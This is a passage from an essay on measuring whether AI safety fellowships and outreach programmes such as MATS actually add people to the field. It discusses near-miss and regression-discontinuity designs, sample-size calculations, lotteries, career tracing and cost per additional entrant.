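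Other programmes admit everyone who meets an absolute standard. Someone at ML4Good gives the example of a bootcamp with 25 places and 100 applicants, of whom only 15 are good enough, and accepts that the 15th and 16th applicants differ little. Researchers can still compare applicants just above and just below the pass mark, but selectors who know the mark in advance could raise their favourites' scores to meet it, which TFA's interviewers could not easily do. The researchers should therefore use the scores selectors gave before discussing the applicants, and check whether scores cluster just above the pass mark.

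It also helps to have at least two people score each application separately. If their scores often differ by two points out of ten, a half-point difference between a fellow and a near miss is mostly luck, which the study depends on. Some evidence suggests that judgements of promise are this unreliable. One senior researcher rated 60 junior AI safety researchers early on and again later, and the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two who did best were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

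The study should use the first score of anyone who applies more than once, for the same reason as in the study of the Army's test.

### Tracing careers

Coffman and colleagues provide a good model for finding out what people went on to do. A computer program first searched for each person's LinkedIn profile. Assistants then checked the match, stopping after ten minutes if they had found nothing, and rated their confidence in each record from 0 to 3. In the researchers' accuracy test, the full search correctly identified 529 profiles, 399 of them through the program alone. It missed the profiles of 46 people, but seven had deleted theirs and ten had apparently blocked access, so only 29 were simple errors.

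An AI safety study would be much smaller, and tracing 340 people would take 170 hours even at half an hour each. Hiding who was admitted would be harder, because a fellow's profile probably lists the fellowship. Coffman and colleagues' assistants could not tell from a profile who had been offered an extra $600. In an AI safety study, one assistant could copy out each person's job title, employer and duties on the chosen date, and another could decide from that information alone whether the job counts.

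Missing records are a greater risk here than in the TFA study because AI safety has no equivalent of TFA's own attendance data, which that study could fall back on. Researchers could ask the main employers for staff lists and funders for grantee lists, then check how the result changes if they assume that all the missing people work in the field, or that none do.

Some near misses will have joined another fellowship, which matters for some questions but not others. Suppose 90% of the people MATS admits complete a fellowship, 30% of its near misses complete one elsewhere, and the share who end up in AI safety is 12 percentage points higher in the admitted group. The 12 points are the effect of an offer from MATS when other fellowships are available. Dividing them by 0.6, the difference in completion rates, gives an effect of 20 points for completing any fellowship, assuming that all fellowships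 work equally well. The first figure is more relevant to a funder deciding whether to support MATS, and the second to one deciding whether fellowships are worthwhile at all.

Pooling data from several programmes would let researchers see when people move between them. It would also provide enough people to study, which few programmes could do alone.

### How many people the study needs

Suppose 40% of near misses work in AI safety after 18 months, and the programme raises this to 55%. The number of people needed in each group is

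$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times [p_1(1-p_1) + p_0(1-p_0)]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

where p₁ is 0.55 and p₀ is 0.40. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The top of the fraction is 7.84 × 0.4875 and the bottom is 0.0225, so n is about 170, or 340 people altogether.

This is enough for a lottery, or for a simple comparison that treats the two groups as equally strong. A regression discontinuity needs more people because it also has to estimate how outcomes change with the score. Since higher scorers are the ones who get in, the data make it hard to separate the effect of admission from the effect of being a stronger applicant. The sample has to grow by a factor of

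$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation between score and admission. If scores follow a bell curve and half the applicants get in, ρ is about 0.80 and the factor is 2.75, the figure given in *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations* (2008). The 340 people become about 940.

The same report gives a factor of only 1.52 when 10% of applicants get in, but that is relative to a lottery that also admits 10%. Such a lottery would need about 960 people because the admitted group is so small, so a selective programme would still need about 1,450 for a regression discontinuity.

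These figures assume that one straight line fits all applicants, from the weakest to the strongest. Researchers usually trust only the scores near the cut-off and discard the rest, which would be about half the data in a typical education study, according to the World Bank blog Development Impact. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education*, by Deke and Dragoset, analysed four such studies and concluded that a regression discontinuity needs 9 to 17 times as many people as a randomised trial.

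The required sample grows further if the cut-off only partly determines who takes part. If crossing it raises participation by 60 percentage points instead of 100, a programme that helps its participants by 15 points produces a difference of only 9 points between the two sides. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so the sample must be 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as large. At TFA, completed service rose by 36 points at the cut-off, which would make the required sample 7.7 times as large.

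| Total number of people needed | Participation jumps by 100 points | By 60 points | By 36 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery or simple comparison | 340 | 940 | 2,600 |
| Regression discontinuity, all scores | 940 | 2,600 | 7,200 |
| Regression discontinuity, scores near the cut-off | 3,100–5,800 | 8,500–16,100 | 23,600–44,600 |

All these totals are approximate. Cattaneo, Titiunik and Vazquez-Bare wrote *rdpower*, software that does the calculation from a programme's actual scores.

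The bottom row is not feasible for AI safety, and most of the second row would be difficult. The best first study is therefore probably the simple comparison that Bol and colleagues used, between the people just above the selection cutoff and those just below it. This comparison has a small bias, since the fellows will be slightly stronger on average. Bol and colleagues checked whether this mattered by comparing neighbouring pairs of ranks elsewhere in the list. The lowest-ranked winners did no better or worse than the winners just above them, and the same was true among the losers, which suggests that a difference of two ranks meant little when it did not decide who got a grant.

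MATS might be able to run this study alone. For summer 2026, mentors ranked 188 applicants as possible fellows, and there were roughly 120 places. If all the places went to people on those lists, about 68 people just missed out. Three rounds of that size would provide around 200 near misses to compare with the lowest-ranked fellows on the same lists. Earlier rounds were smaller, so getting results before 2028 would require other programmes to join in.

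A smaller study could still be informative if it reported a range. With 60 people in each group and the same rates as before, the estimated effect would be 15 percentage points, give or take 18. That would leave open whether the programme works, but it would make an effect of 50 points very hard to believe, and some programmes seem to assume at least that much in their publicity.

### People far from the line

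The most serious objection to comparing applicants on either side of the admissions cutoff is that it leaves out the strongest ones. If three people in a 15-person bootcamp do more good than the other 12 together, comparing the 15th and 16th applicants doesn't measure the effect on the people the organisers run it for. Suppose a study of a 100-person programme finds that admission raised the chance of entering the field by 15 percentage points for the 20 fellows nearest the cutoff. That amounts to three additional entrants, but the programme could have added none or dozens from the other 80 fellows.

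The result would still help a funder decide whether to pay for ten more places, but it would be much less useful for deciding whether to close the programme.

Near-miss studies cannot fill this gap, because no programme rejects its best applicants. People who turn down an offer are a poor comparison group, as they were at TFA, because some will already have a job in the field. Pooling results across programmes could help a little. An applicant near the cutoff at a very selective fellowship would probably be among the best at a less selective course, so similar effects near both cutoffs would suggest that the effect on the strongest applicants is not very different. This would be only weak evidence, because the two programmes also offer different things. Employers could also name the alumni whose work they value most, and researchers could then check what those people were doing when they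 applied.

### Lotteries and outreach

A lottery would avoid comparing slightly stronger people with slightly weaker ones, and programmes could still admit their best applicants as usual. With 120 places, MATS could fill 80 in the normal way and draw lots among 80 borderline applicants for the other 40. Each round would add 40 people to each group, so reaching 170 in each would take five rounds. At three rounds a year, with an 18-month wait after the last, getting a result would take nearly three years. Several programmes holding lotteries at once could reach 170 sooner, but they would still have to wait the 18 months.

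MATS's leaders have good reason to be wary of a lottery. Mentors volunteer their time and want to work only with the best people, and the leaders say that good mentors are much rarer than good fellows. A lottery would therefore have to choose only between people on a mentor's list whom the mentor had said they would be equally happy to take. Mentors who see a clear difference between their second and third choices would not take part, and the result would not apply to their fellows.

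When the scores are mostly noise, chance already decides who gets a place. An announced lottery at least treats borderline applicants equally, though some people find it unfair that a strong applicant could lose a place by chance. Some suggest giving the losers a certificate saying that they reached the final draw. This seems kind, and it would also help researchers, because if the losers with certificates did as well as the fellows, employers must have valued the selection more than the training.

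Neither a lottery nor a near-miss study covers people who never apply, and recruitment may have its largest effect on them. A student who has never heard of AI safety is less likely to enter the field without recruitment than one who has already applied. To measure this effect, a funder could pick a large number of universities, pay for courses or student groups at a random half of them, and count how many students from each half work in AI safety three years later.

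Few students would enter the field at either kind of university, so the study would have to be large. Suppose 2 in 1,000 computer science students enter AI safety without outreach, and outreach doubles this to 4. By the formula above, each half of the study would need about 11,700 students. Students in the same department influence one another, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated students. With 200 students per department, even a slight similarity between classmates (a correlation of 0.005) would double the number needed in each half to about 23,500 students, or nearly 120 departments.

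Researchers could list people who had entered AI safety by any route, including other programmes, and look up where each had studied, instead of searching for all 47,000 students. This method would miss anyone not on the list, so the researchers would have to compile the list in the same way for both halves and without knowing which universities had received the money.

The programme could still affect students outside the chosen universities, for example if a course puts its lectures online, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. Extra students from the chosen universities could also take fellowship places that students elsewhere would have had. The comparison would then show a gain even if no more people entered the field overall.

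### Cost per additional entrant

A hypothetical example shows why a funder should pay for such a study. A programme spends $3 million on 60 fellows, and 48 of them (80%) go on to work in AI safety, a cost of $62,500 per placement. If 36 of the fellows (60%) would have entered the field anyway, the programme has added only 12 people, at a cost of $250,000 each.

| Share of fellows who would have entered anyway | Additional entrants | Cost of each |
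|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48 | $62,500 |
| 20% | 36 | $83,300 |
| 40% | 24 | $125,000 |
| 60% | 12 | $250,000 |
| 70% | 6 | $500,000 |
| 75% | 3 | $1 million |
| 80% | 0 | – |

As the share increases, the cost per person rises slowly at first and then very fast. The difference between a share of 20% and one of 40% is about $42,000 per person, but between 60% and 75% it is $750,000. A funder's guess is therefore least reliable in the lower half of the table, where programmes whose applicants are already keen are most likely to be.

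The share who would have entered anyway must be a share of all the fellows, not just of those who found jobs. If 60% of the 48 people with jobs would have entered anyway, the programme added 19 people, at a cost of about $156,000 each. Alumni surveys that cover only people now working in AI safety give a share of those with jobs, which is easy to mistake for a share of all the fellows.

A study would narrow the range but wouldn't identify a single row as correct. If it estimated an effect of 20 points, give or take 15, the programme would have added between 3 and 21 people, at a cost of between $143,000 and $1 million each. Even a range that wide could inform a decision. A funder who would pay up to $100,000 for an additional researcher would know to fund something else, unless the programme had other benefits.

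A programme could also add work by bringing people into the field earlier. Suppose the 12 additional entrants each stay for three years, adding 36 years of work, and the 36 fellows who would have entered anyway each start six months sooner, adding another 18. The programme would then cost about $56,000 per year of work gained, excluding salaries. Displacement would raise the cost. If four of the 12 take jobs that equally good people would have filled, and those people leave the field, the cost per additional entrant rises from $250,000 to $375,000.

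A funder considering an expansion should use the cost of the extra places, which may be well below the average. The programme already has an office, staff and a selection process, so ten more fellows might cost $30,000 each instead of $50,000. If a near-miss study finds an effect of 15 percentage points, those ten places would add 1.5 people to the field for $300,000, or $200,000 per person added. A near-miss study is particularly suited to this calculation because it measures the effect on applicants near the admission line, who are the people who would fill the extra places.
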